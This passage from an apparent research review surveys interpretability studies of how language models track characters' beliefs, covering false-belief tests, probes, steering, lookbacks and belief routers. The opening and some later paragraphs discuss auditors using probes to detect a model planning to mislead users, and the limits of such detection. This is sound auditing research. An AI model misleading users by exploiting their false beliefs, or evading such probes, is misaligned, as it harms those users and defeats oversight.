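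A probe trained to predict that a model will later mislead a user could work in the same way. It might respond only to signs in the prompt that deception is likely, which a human reader could also notice, and not to any intention in the model. It could still be a useful warning, since an auditor may want to know that deception is likely whatever the cause. But the auditor couldn't cite it as evidence of a hidden plan, and removing the direction it uses might not prevent the deception. Showing that the model planned the deception would require an intervention that changed both the deception and the steps leading up to it.

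An intervention can also make it look as if a model doesn't use a position that it does use. Maar and colleagues found that Gemma-3-27B still rhymed well when they stopped later tokens from attending to only the line break or only the last word of the first line. It failed only when they blocked both. An auditor who had blocked just the line break would have concluded that the model doesn't use it, even though putting a different rhyme there redirects the ending about two-thirds of the time.

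## Do language models represent what other people believe?

Language models can often answer questions about what characters in a story believe, and researchers have found directions in model activations that encode these beliefs. It is less clear whether models use this information consistently enough to count as having theory of mind, the ability to infer other people's mental states. The question matters to auditors because a model can set out to mislead someone only if it represents, in some form, what that person believes.

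### The false-belief task

The standard test is a story in which a character's belief differs from the facts. In the version that Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith introduced in 1985, a doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, a doll called Anne moves the marble to a box. The experimenter then asks a child where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, where Sally still believes the marble is. A child who says "the box" has given the marble's real location instead.

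In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) recount results from an earlier version of the test, from 1983, in which a boy's mother moves his chocolate to another cupboard. None of the three- and four-year-olds pointed to the right cupboard, compared with 57% of children aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine.

Sally's belief has to be false because, if she had seen the marble moved, a child who was thinking only about where the marble is would also correctly answer "the box." But a child could pass a test with only false-belief stories by always naming the marble's first location. A careful test therefore also includes a true-belief version of each story, in which Sally sees the move, and checks that the answer changes.

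### The dispute over behaviour

In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's GPT models solved false-belief tasks about as often as young children and argued that the ability had emerged from learning to predict text. The same year, Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to the stories made models fail.

Kosinski's later test set includes control stories that expose this weakness. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and doesn't look inside, so she believes it contains chocolate. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested Meta's Llama-3-8B on the set. The model was right 66% of the time on stories of this kind, but only 42% of the time when the container was open. In stories about moved objects, it was right 48% of the time when the character was away during the move and 23.5% when she or he was present.

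James Strachan and colleagues gave large proprietary models a broader set of tests in 2024 and found that they did about as well as adults. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, used simple stories in which Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red and Carol sees only Anna paint it. The model has to say what colour Carol thinks the cup is. Three open models with about 3 billion parameters failed, but three with about 7 billion succeeded. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors, and both are well behind the best models of late 2026, so a story like this can't reveal much about a new release.

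Harder questions did reveal differences between older models. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) lists results for GPT-4 on BigToM, a set of stories with two possible answers each. GPT-4 was right 98% of the time when it had to infer a false belief from what the character had seen, and 81% when it had to predict what the character would do. When it had to infer a false belief from the character's action, it scored 53%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

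### What word statistics can explain

A model might pass these tests by picking up patterns in how people write about beliefs, without keeping track of who knows what. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, investigated this by comparing 41 open models with 613 people on 12 stories, each in 16 versions. In one story, David stores wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The versions varied whether David saw the move, whether the last sentence began "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and the order in which the story mentioned the two places. For each version, the researchers calculated

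$$\text{log odds} = \log p(\text{start}) - \log p(\text{end})$$

from the probabilities the model gave to the original and final locations. The result should be positive if David missed the move and negative if he saw it.

Only 14 of the 41 models responded reliably to what the character knew. Average accuracy was 56.4%, and the best models reached 74.5%, compared with 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. No model's log odds fully accounted for people's answers. Whether David had seen the move still helped predict those answers after the researchers controlled for the log odds. Trott and colleagues conclude that the statistics of language can produce some sensitivity to beliefs, but less than people have.

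This conclusion applies only to the models they tested. They left out the leading closed models, which they accept might do better. A larger model could also learn from text what these didn't. Even a model that matched people perfectly wouldn't settle whether models represent beliefs. "Word statistics" describes what a model learns from, and a model could learn from text how to keep track of beliefs.

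### The effect of "thinks"

Kouwenhoven and colleagues ran the same stories on 17 open models and found that the wording of the last sentence mattered a great deal. With "thinks", the models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. The clearest figures come from OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer has published the training data and many intermediate versions. Converting the accuracy scores at the end of pre-training into the share of answers that named the original location gives:

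| Model | "thinks", character missed the move | "thinks", character saw it | "goes to get", character missed the move | "goes to get", character saw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 56% | 31% | 4% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 94% | 81% | 54% | 10% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 98% | 65% | 83% | 25% |

With either wording, a model that tracked the character's knowledge perfectly would name the original location 100% of the time when the character had missed the move and 0% of the time when the character had watched it. With the word "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model named it 94% and 81% of the time, so most of its success on false beliefs came from that word. With the other wording, the shares were 54% and 10%, which made the model less accurate on false beliefs but much more responsive to what the character knew.

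A plausible reason for this is that people tend to say "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" when they doubt it or know it to be false, and "Alex knows" when they are sure it is true. A model could learn from such sentences that "thinks" signals a mistaken belief. Trott and colleagues found the same bias in people. Its size was near the middle of the models' range, so word statistics could fully explain this part of human behaviour.

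Kouwenhoven and colleagues then isolated a "think" direction in the 7-billion-parameter chat model by subtracting its activations for "goes to get" sentences from those for "thinks" sentences. Adding this direction to the activations for "goes to get" sentences in other stories made the model more accurate on false beliefs and less accurate on true ones, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Steering can therefore raise a model's false-belief score without making it better at working out what a character knows.

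### When the ability appears in training

OLMo 2 learned grammar long before it could handle false beliefs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that it passed 80% on a grammar test after 0.05% of its training text, but did better than chance on false beliefs only after 12.5%. (They describe this as about 25 times longer, whereas the percentages imply 250 times, so one of the figures must be wrong.)

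*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (Rivière, Jones and Trott, 2026) compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family trained on roughly a tenth as much text. Pythia models of every size stayed at chance, as did the smallest OLMo 2 model. Only the OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters improved, late in pre-training. A model seems to need both enough parameters and enough training text to improve.

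The researchers also asked factual questions, such as where the object was at the end of the story. The 13-billion-parameter model generally learned to answer these earlier and more accurately than the belief questions. We would expect this order if the model works out beliefs from a record of what happened.

But when the last sentence was about what Marta thinks, the model oddly favoured the garage, even though Marta had moved the wine to the fridge herself. It was more likely to make this mistake when David had missed the move. It also couldn't identify who had put the object in its original place. The model may have learned that someone in a story like this has a false belief without reliably linking that belief to the right person.

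Tuning on instructions and human preferences helped the 13-billion-parameter model with false beliefs in "goes to get" sentences, but across Kouwenhoven's wider sample, training for reasoning made models worse at the same kind of question. The test compared the probabilities of the two locations immediately after the story, though, so the reasoning models could not write out any reasoning first.

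### Reading beliefs from activations

Zhu and colleagues looked for beliefs inside Mistral-7B-Instruct, using BigToM stories. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. They followed each story with a statement, for example that the pitcher contains oat milk, and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head, they trained one linear probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor would think it was.

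Many attention heads indicated whether the statement was true. Most were no better than chance at indicating what Noor would think, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy.

If Noor saw the swap, she will accept "almond" and reject "oat", and if she missed it, she will do the opposite. Her answer depends on both what the statement says and what she saw, and neither predicts it alone. A linear probe can't predict her answer by adding a direction for one to a direction for the other, so it can succeed only if the activations already combine the two. As with any probe, success doesn't show that the model uses this information.

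Later studies found similar results in other models. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) repeated the experiment on LLaVA-Next-Video, a model that takes video as well as text, and found heads that encode both the character's view and the true state. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2024) probed the residual stream of 12 Pythia and Llama-2 models with up to 70 billion parameters, and added controls that the original experiment lacked. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored at chance, which suggests that the real probes weren't just fitting noise. The real probes also kept most of their accuracy when limited to the few directions along which the activations varied most. They could read the truth of the statement from the first layers and the character's belief from the middle ones. Results were better for larger models and for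 fine-tuned ones, and fine-tuning made the most difference in smaller models.

The same study found that the representations of characters' beliefs depended on the prompt. The researchers tried four changes:

- adding ten random tokens to the statement
- adding a second statement from an unrelated story
- specifying that the statement referred to the end of the story
- stating what the character believed at the start

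The researchers expected the first two changes to make the probes less accurate and the last two to make them more accurate. An earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Mental State Representations in Language Models* (2024), reports that the representations were sensitive even to changes that should have helped. An auditor using such a probe to check how a model represents a user's beliefs could get different results from two phrasings of the same conversation.

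### Steering the answers

Zhu and colleagues tested whether Mistral uses this information. They trained another probe to recognise all four combinations of the two labels, then steered the most informative attention heads towards "true for the character but false in fact". They did the same with DeepSeek-7B.

| Model and steering | True beliefs | False beliefs | Both versions of a story |
|---|---|---|---|
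| Mistral, none | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral, belief direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek, none | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek, belief direction | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The last column is the most informative, because a model can't get both versions right by always favouring the same answer. Mistral improved a lot on this measure, but DeepSeek hardly improved, although its score on false beliefs rose by 27 points. After steering, DeepSeek got exactly one version right in 61% of stories, up from 46%. This would result if steering often made it give the outdated answer whether or not the character had seen the change.

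Steering Mistral along the simpler direction, taken from the probe for the character's belief alone, had almost no effect. As in the earlier comparison of steering methods, a direction that is useful for detecting a concept may be a poor one for changing the output. Steering along the direction that did work on belief questions also improved Mistral's predictions of characters' actions, raising its accuracy on false beliefs from 30% to 40%.

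Bortoletto and colleagues used a simpler method to improve performance, steering with the difference between the model's mean activations for right and wrong answers. Chulo and Joshi (2026), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, applied this method to Gemma-3-4B and raised its accuracy on 1,000 false-belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. Each question had two options, so the steered model still scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The reported test also contained no true-belief questions, so the gain could be the same kind of shift that Kouwenhoven and colleagues produced with their "think" direction.

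Chulo and Joshi attribute the gain to emotional understanding, because steering increased the activity of probes for emotional processes and decreased that of probes for analytical ones. But they didn't change the emotional activations separately to see whether this affected the answers, so the increase may be a side effect of steering.

In *CoSToM*, Li, Shi and Deng (2026) tried to improve how models use their inferences. They describe a model that correctly infers that its negotiating partner wants firewood, then offers water. To find which layers hold this information, they took activations from one copy of a model as it read a dialogue, inserted them into a second copy, and asked that copy about the speakers' beliefs, desires and intentions. Activations from the early layers generally gave the best answers. Li and colleagues conclude that the early layers encode mental states. A simpler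 explanation is that early activations are still close to the original text, so the second copy could have read the dialogue and made the inference itself. That would also fit better with Bortoletto and colleagues' finding that characters' beliefs become readable only in the middle layers.

They then trained small add-on modules in the early layers so that the second copy's answers about mental states became more accurate. They report that this improved dialogue in negotiation and persuasion, which is more useful than a higher score on a story test. However, the method is closer to fine-tuning than to the steering described elsewhere, since it changes the model's weights. The result shows that training on questions about mental states can improve conversation, but not that the original model already contained the knowledge and didn't use it.

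### Damaging a few parameters

Wu and colleagues looked for the parameters that theory of mind depends on. They estimated how sensitive a model's performance on belief tasks was to each parameter, then selected the most sensitive ones, excluding those that were also important for predicting ordinary text. They replaced each selected parameter with the average value in its weight matrix. Altering about one parameter in 100,000 could be enough to impair performance on the belief tasks, while altering random parameters had no effect.

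Across all the belief stories and their controls, the average score fell from 61.7% to 49.0% for Llama-3-8B and from 66.9% to 43.4% for Qwen2.5-7B. These drops are worst cases, because the researchers tried many amounts of damage and reported the one that lowered each model's score most.

The altered models also became worse at copying text and, in most cases, at a general knowledge test, so the damage wasn't specific to beliefs. Wu and colleagues traced the problem to the way these models encode word order, and found no comparable set of parameters in Jamba, which handles word order differently. A model that loses track of word order will struggle with any story in which it matters who did what and when. In the chat version of Llama-3-8B, accuracy on false beliefs about the contents of containers rose from 87.5% to 96%, while accuracy when the container was open fell from 41% to 17%. The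 experiment identifies parameters that these models need for belief tasks, but it gives little reason to think that those parameters store a theory of mind.

### From a decodable belief to theory of mind

The claim that a model represents a character's belief requires evidence that the information a probe reads also affects the model's answers in the right way. The steering results for Mistral provide some evidence, because steering along the belief direction made the model better at distinguishing a character who saw the change from one who didn't. The results for DeepSeek are much weaker.

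Even Mistral may not store beliefs separately from facts. Steele and colleagues found that other models hold both in the same subspace, and that a different mechanism selects between them when the model is asked a question.

Theory of mind requires more than this. Steele and colleagues cite four criteria from the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein for when an internal state counts as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. These criteria also help in judging how a model represents someone else's belief. Large models are accurate on simple stories, and steering gives some evidence of use. The effect of "thinks" and the sensitivity to prompts count against uniformity. The mistake about Marta counts against coherence, because a model that knew who had moved the wine and what follows from that would not expect her to look in the garage.

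A sceptic could explain most of the successes with a rule such as "if the character was away, name the old location". Defenders can reply that a rule covering every object, place and way of missing an event would be hard to tell apart from tracking beliefs. People also make mistakes on these stories and share the bias about "thinks", yet nobody concludes that they lack theory of mind. The disagreement is therefore largely about how general the ability is, and there is little evidence about this from models' internals. Most of that evidence comes from short stories that explicitly state whether the character saw the change, and from models much weaker than the current best.

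Part of the dispute is about definitions, which experiments on activations cannot settle. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ToM4AI 2026*, write that researchers still disagree about what theory of mind is and whether its causes in humans and animals matter for machines. If theory of mind requires the motives and social pressures that shaped it in people, a model could track others' beliefs perfectly and still lack it.

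Without settling that question, an auditor can ask whether a model represents what its user believes, and whether this changes what the model tells the user. The story experiments don't test this, because the character is never the person the model is talking to. The negotiation and persuasion dialogues come closer, but the researchers trained the model to represent its partner's state of mind and then measured whether the conversation improved. None of these studies tested whether an unmodified model used a user's false belief to mislead them.

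## By what steps does a model work out what a character believes?

The models researchers have examined most closely label the words of a story as they process it, recording who did what to which object. When asked what a character believes, they match these labels to find the answer. The evidence for this is strong for very short stories, but much of the same mechanism also handles text unrelated to beliefs.

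### Two characters and two drinks

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the process in stories like this one. Bob and Carla are working in a busy restaurant. Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model has to answer a question about what one of them believes a container holds. If the question is what Bob believes the cup contains, the right answer is "unknown", because nothing suggests that he saw Carla fill it. The prompt includes the rule that characters only form beliefs about actions they perform or observe.

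The researchers tried 15 models and analysed the three that scored above 80% both with and without statements about who could see whom: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Gemma-3-27B, the open model that uses the line break when it rhymes, got 53% right without such statements and 39% with them. Each experiment used 80 pairs of stories, and the model answered the questions about all of them correctly. The layer numbers below are for Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers.

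The researchers call the central operation a lookback. It works like a cloakroom ticket, where one copy of a number stays with the coat and the owner uses the other to get the coat back. In the model, one copy of a label (the address) sits beside information the model may need later (the payload). Another copy (the pointer) goes to the token where the model needs that information. Attention then matches the pointer to the address and brings the payload to that token. This is sensible when the question comes after the story, because the model doesn't have to prepare an answer to every possible question.

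The labels record order of appearance. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, and the containers and drinks have labels of the same kind. By the middle layers, the words for the drinks hold everything the model needs for two lookbacks:

| Word | Address for the binding lookback | Its payload | Address for the answer lookback | Its payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| beer | first character, first container | "first drink" | "first drink" | beer |
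| coffee | second character, second container | "second drink" | "second drink" | coffee |

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. The model then goes through these steps:

1. In layers 20 to 34, "Carla" carries the label "second character" and "cup" carries "second container".
2. The model copies both labels to "coffee", where they have their effect in layers 33 to 38.
3. The words "Carla" and "cup" in the question pass the same two labels to the last token of the prompt, a colon after "Answer".
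4. In the binding lookback, the labels at the colon match the address on "coffee", and the model retrieves "second drink". The colon carries this label from about layer 34 to layer 52.
5. In the answer lookback, between layers 52 and 56, "second drink" matches the other address on "coffee", and the model retrieves the word itself.

### An answer that neither run gave

The most striking evidence for these labels is a patching experiment in which the model gave an answer it had not given in either of the original runs. In the first run, the question was about Carla's cup and the model answered "coffee". In the second, Carla's sentence came before Bob's and the drinks were new, so the answer was "tea". The researchers then took the activation at the colon from the second run and inserted it into the first. What should happen depends on what that activation carries:

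| What the activation carries | Expected answer in the first story |
|---|---|
| the drink itself | tea |
| the names "Carla" and "cup" | coffee |
| the position of the right drink | beer |

When the researchers patched any layer from 34 to 52, the answer changed to "beer". The right drink in the second story was the one that came first, which in the first story was Bob's beer. After layer 56, the same patch produced "tea" in all 80 cases, as expected if the model has retrieved the word by then. Beer is the only other drink in the story, so random errors might occasionally produce it, but they wouldn't do so this consistently or switch to "tea" a few layers later.

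Two further tests support the binding lookback. In one, the researchers exchanged the activations of "beer" and "coffee" with those of the same words in a version of the story with its sentences reversed. This changed the words' labels but not the words, and in layers 33 to 38 it made the model name the wrong drink. In the other, they changed the labels on the characters and containers. This alone had little effect, as the account predicts, because the pointer and the address both come from those labels and still match after the change. When they also held the drinks' activations fixed, so that only the pointer changed, the model named the other drink.

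Prakash and colleagues found the same pattern in the other two models. In Llama-3-70B they also got these results by swapping only a small subspace of the activation, but they lacked the computing power to repeat this on the others.

However, these stories don't separate belief from fact. Bob is right about the bottle because he filled it himself, so "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" has the same answer as "What does the bottle contain?" A model could do well by linking Bob, the bottle and the beer, and answering "unknown" when asked about a character and container that the story didn't connect.

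### When one character watches another

The second version of the task depends more on what the characters know. It adds the sentences "Bob can observe Carla's actions. Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." Bob now knows that the cup contains coffee, although he didn't put it there.

Prakash and colleagues propose a third lookback for this, in which the model forms a label at the sentence about who can see whom, keeps one copy there and puts another at the question. When the two copies match, the model brings information about the character being watched to the question.

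To test this, they used pairs of stories in which a character either could or could not see the other. Patching the sentence about visibility changed the answer from "unknown" to the right drink in layers 10 to 23. Patching the question and answer tokens did so only after layer 31. Neither patch worked alone in the layers between these ranges, but patching both places together worked from layer 10 onwards. A lookback explains the gap, because in those layers the model has already made both copies of the label but has not yet matched them, so changing only one copy prevents the match. If the model had instead moved the information from the sentence to the question, one patch or the other should have worked at every layer.

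What the model retrieves is less certain. It may be the order label of the watched character, since blocking attention to the earlier sentence about that character's action made the model less accurate. Because there were only two characters, the researchers couldn't tell a label for Carla from one that just means "the other person". The prompt also states who can see whom and how seeing leads to belief. The experiment therefore shows how a model applies a rule it has been given, but provides less evidence about whether the model would work out for itself that Sally can't see into the room she has left.

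### A slot for the value and a router for the question

Steele and colleagues studied how models handle a character's belief that conflicts with reality. One of their prompts is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or just "The cup is". It usually completes the last of these with the real colour. The researchers used distributed alignment search, described earlier, to find subspaces that control the answer in Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B.

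The researchers found that one subspace, at the word for the colour, controls both what the model says Anna believes and what it says is true. A subspace trained on one question had 87% to 95% of its full effect on the other, depending on the model, compared with about 3% for a random subspace. They call this subspace a value slot because it holds a colour without marking it as a belief or a fact.

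A linear probe on the same words in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct identified with perfect accuracy whether a colour came from the sentence about Anna or the one about reality. So the distinction is present in the activation, but not in the part of it that controls the answer. An auditor who relied on the probe would probably look for the separation between belief and reality in the wrong place.

The model seems to separate belief from reality at the question. The researchers took a component of the activation from an unrelated prompt, such as one in which someone believes a hat is green, and inserted it at the end of "The cup is". The model's answer changed from the real colour, red, to the colour Anna believed, blue. If the component carried a colour, the answer should have been "green". The equivalent change from belief to reality also worked. Both changes worked in every test case, and neither ever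 produced the colour from the unrelated prompt. The researchers call this component a router, since it selects which stored colour the model reports. Belief and reality have separate routers, and using one in place of the other recovered at most 28% of the effect.

A subspace search can find a route that a model doesn't normally use. Steele and colleagues checked for this by removing the routers from ordinary runs. Removing the belief router cut OLMo-2-7B's accuracy on belief questions from 96% to zero, and removing the reality router cut its accuracy on factual questions from 100% to 2%. Removing a random subspace of the same size made almost no difference. The removals are better evidence than the swaps, partly because one of the swap controls failed. Inserting the belief component into a question that already asked about belief should have changed nothing, but in the Qwen models it disrupted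 some of the answers.

### Stated and inferred beliefs

The prompt about Anna states her belief. In the previous section's story about Carol, the model has to infer her belief from the fact that she saw Anna paint the cup but didn't see Ben paint it. Steele and colleagues found that models represent both kinds of belief in largely the same subspace. In the base models, a subspace trained on one kind had 74% to 97% of its full effect on the other. Instruction tuning made the two directions less even in Qwen2.5-7B, where a subspace trained on stated beliefs had 47% of its full effect on inferred ones, and a subspace trained on inferred beliefs had 89% of its full effect on stated ones.

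In stories that didn't state the belief, changing whom Carol saw from Anna to Ben made Qwen2.5-7B change its answer to Ben's colour in 99% of 200 cases. The figures for Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral-7B were almost identical. When a story did state the belief, adding a sentence about who saw what left the answer unchanged in 95% to 100% of cases. This is strong evidence that the models use what a character saw to infer a belief. But because the test changes only the text, it doesn't show which parts of the model make the inference.

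Without worked examples, models go from failing to succeeding on the Carol stories between about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-3B got 87% right, but its accuracy varied by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter Carol saw had acted first or last. Pythia-2.8B mostly named the last colour mentioned. The larger models answered correctly in either order.

Part of this shift comes from how the researchers asked the question. With four worked examples in the prompt, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model got 87% right regardless of the order. The examples didn't help it keep a belief separate from a conflicting fact, and its answers about beliefs got worse. The comparison also mixes model families, since the researchers tested only Qwen at both sizes.

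### Belief heads in Pythia-1B

A third account comes from *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a group of AI agents, built on Claude Opus 4.7, that propose explanations of how models work and run experiments to test them. In results published in August 2026, the agents reported finding individual attention heads that handle beliefs.

Here the conflict is between a belief stated in the prompt and a fact the model learned in training. The prompt might say that James believes the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, when it is in New Jersey. The model then has to complete a sentence about where James thinks the final is, or about where it is in reality. The system ranked the heads by how sensitive performance on each type of question was to their parameters, then set the output of the top heads to zero. In Pythia-1B, this gave the following results:

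| Heads removed | Accuracy on belief questions | Accuracy on factual questions | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 78% | 7.96 |
| One head in layer 4 | 34% | 71% | 8.05 |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 | 100% | 21% | 8.23 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so the small increases mean the damage was fairly specific. Removing random heads had little effect on either type of question.

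Guessing would score 50%, because the researchers compared the probabilities of only two answers. Scores of 34% and 21% therefore mean the model switched to the other answer instead of losing track of both. Without the three later heads, the model gave James's answer to every belief question and to 79% of the factual ones.

Wang and colleagues interpret these results as a "mechanism theory of belief". A simpler explanation is that the layer 4 head helps the model repeat what the prompt says, while the later heads help it recall what it learned in training. A prompt that gives the wrong city without mentioning anyone's belief, such as one about a misprinted ticket, could distinguish the two explanations. If the layer 4 head mainly repeats text, it should matter just as much for that prompt.

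The ability's early appearance in training also favours the simpler explanation. Pythia-1B was already good at the belief questions after 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps. Yet in the studies described in the previous section, Pythia models of every size stayed at chance on stories where they had to infer a false belief. The head may be important for reporting a belief stated in the prompt, but there is no evidence that it helps infer one.

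The system found a similar head for belief questions in six other open models from the Pythia, OLMo and Qwen2.5 families. The heads for factual questions were harder to isolate in larger models, and in Pythia-2.8B and OLMo-7B the system needed a set of 25. Strengthening the heads for the type of question asked raised accuracy by 8.8 percentage points in Pythia-1B, compared with 3.1 for a hint in the prompt. The largest gain, 15.3 points, came in Pythia-410M, the one model where the system had found no clean set of heads. The gains are therefore weak evidence that these particular heads are responsible for beliefs.

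### Do the three accounts fit together?

The accounts could describe different parts of one process. In all of them, the model stores a value at the word where it appeared and selects it when it reads the question. Steele and colleagues suggest that a lookback works out any belief that must be inferred and writes it to the value slot, while a stated belief goes there directly. They also suggest that the router may be close to the pointer in a lookback.

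In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) say their first study showed that lookbacks and routers are two stages of one mechanism. They were more cautious in the first study, where they noted that they had changed the activation at the question without examining how attention matched it to the story, and that they would need to examine this before treating the router as a pointer.

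The router and the label seem to carry different information. In the restaurant stories, the label at the colon meant "first" or "second". The router picked out the believed colour every time. Steele and colleagues randomised whether the belief or the fact came first, so a router that was only a label of this kind should have picked out the believed colour about half of the time. The results could be reconciled if the router helps specify whose version of events to look up and the model then finds the position of the value, but neither study tested this.

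The role of the belief heads in this process is less clear. The companion paper traces the last step, in which the model writes its answer, to a few late attention heads, with different heads for reality and for the alternative. These heads are in layers 16 to 20 of Pythia-2.8B, whereas Wang and colleagues found their main belief head in layer 5 of the same model. The early head could move the information and the later ones could write it out, but the studies used different prompts, so the heads may do unrelated jobs.

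A direct test would apply all three methods to one model and one set of stories. The existing studies come closest to this with Qwen2.5-14B. Prakash's team examined the instruction-tuned version, and Steele's team examined the base version.

### Is the machinery specific to beliefs?

Most of the mechanism is not specific to belief. In their companion paper, Steele and colleagues replaced Anna's belief with a painting, a dream, a film, the past, a hypothetical situation and other contexts in which a cup could have a different colour. They trained a subspace to switch the answer in one kind of context and applied it unchanged to the others. On a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is full control, the average effect was 0.73 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.71 in Falcon3-3B. Belief did not stand out from the other contexts, so the router seems to separate reality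 from any alternative to it.

These are the same three small models that failed the story about Carol, so a model can evidently have this kind of router and still not reliably work out what someone believes from what they saw.

Order labels are even more general. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes them as a common finding in research on entity binding, or how things are linked to their properties. If box A contains an apple, box B a banana and box C cherries, a model asked about the fruit in box B uses the label for "second" to find the banana. This task involves no beliefs, and the restaurant stories without statements about visibility could be the same task with people's names added.

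Position isn't the only kind of label, either. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, ran a test much like the one with beer, coffee and tea. (Geiger also worked on the lookback study.) The first prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the second, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers inserted the activation at the end of the second prompt into the first. Three mechanisms predict three different answers:

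- A position label leads to "jam", because the right answer in the second prompt came second.
- A label for the name in the question leads to "ale", which is what Ann loves in the first prompt.
- A direct pointer to the answer leads to "pie", wherever it appears.

All three mechanisms appeared in nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. In lists of 20 groups, position determined the answer near the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. For Gemma-2-2B, a formula combining the three mechanisms matched the model's predictions with a similarity of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. A formula using position alone scored 0.44, worse than treating every answer as equally likely. So the lookback account is probably incomplete for stories with many characters, even if it is accurate for a story with two people and two drinks.

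False-belief stories usually involve a change, such as Anne moving the marble, and models handle some changes crudely. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of boxes and their contents, followed by instructions to put in, remove or move objects. In CodeLlama-13B, probes on the last token of the prompt identified the contents of the box named in the question with nearly 90% accuracy. Probes for the whole arrangement of boxes scored below 30% on objects mentioned in the prompt. The model appears to gather the relevant information once the question makes clear what it needs, rather than keep an up-to-date record as it reads.

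Adding an object uses a circuit much like the one for ordinary binding. To remove an object, the model instead tags it as removed, regardless of where it is. The researchers predicted that this would cause mistakes in unusual cases and tested some. If a hat is in box 3 and the prompt says to remove the hat from box 0, the hat should stay in box 3. CodeLlama-13B wrongly omitted the hat 84% of the time, and Llama-3.1-70B did so 49% of the time. Erasing the tag corrected 66% of CodeLlama-13B's mistakes and 59% of Llama-3.1-70B's.

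The same tag could cause errors about beliefs. If Anne takes the marble out of the basket while Sally is away, Sally still thinks the basket contains a marble. A model that tags the marble as removed for every character might fail to output that belief, even though it still stores who put the marble there. None of the belief studies above tested this.

The step most likely to be specific to beliefs is the one that uses what a character saw. Binding alone can't explain why Bob knows about the coffee only when he can see Carla, or why changing who Carol saw changes her belief. But a model might treat "Bob can observe Carla" as just another link between two names. Replacing "can observe" with an unrelated link, such as "is taller than", would help show whether the visibility lookback responds to seeing or to any stated relation. Even if it responds to any relation, a model that combines general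 memory with information about who saw what would still be tracking beliefs, at least in simple cases, and people presumably rely on ordinary memory for this too.

### What the model reports and what it infers

An intervention that changes the value a model reports doesn't necessarily change how the model uses that value. In their companion paper, Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna, and red and brown ones to Ben. Intervening on one subspace changed the reported colour every time but never changed who received the object. Intervening on another always changed the recipient, but changed the reported colour only 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where intervening on the colour subspace also changed the recipient in 49% of cases.

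This result comes from single training runs on two small models, and the task doesn't require inferring beliefs. If the result also holds for beliefs, one subspace could control what a model says a user believes while another controls how the model treats the user. An auditor who found only the first might wrongly conclude that it controls both.

### Longer stories and nested beliefs

These mechanisms were all found in text far simpler than a real conversation. Steele and colleagues used a handful of templates and mostly four colours. When Prakash and colleagues added a third character, container and drink to their stories, all three of their models could still answer correctly if the stories had no statements about visibility, but none could do so consistently if they did. There is therefore no evidence for the visibility lookback in stories with more than two characters.

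They also tested Llama-3-70B on BigToM, whose stories are more varied and include false beliefs. Order labels and answers appeared at similar layers to those for the restaurant stories, with the position of the answer in layers 33 to 51 and the answer itself after layer 59. But the model represented them in different subspaces. An auditor who located a belief in one kind of text might therefore have to search again in another, even if the model followed the same steps.

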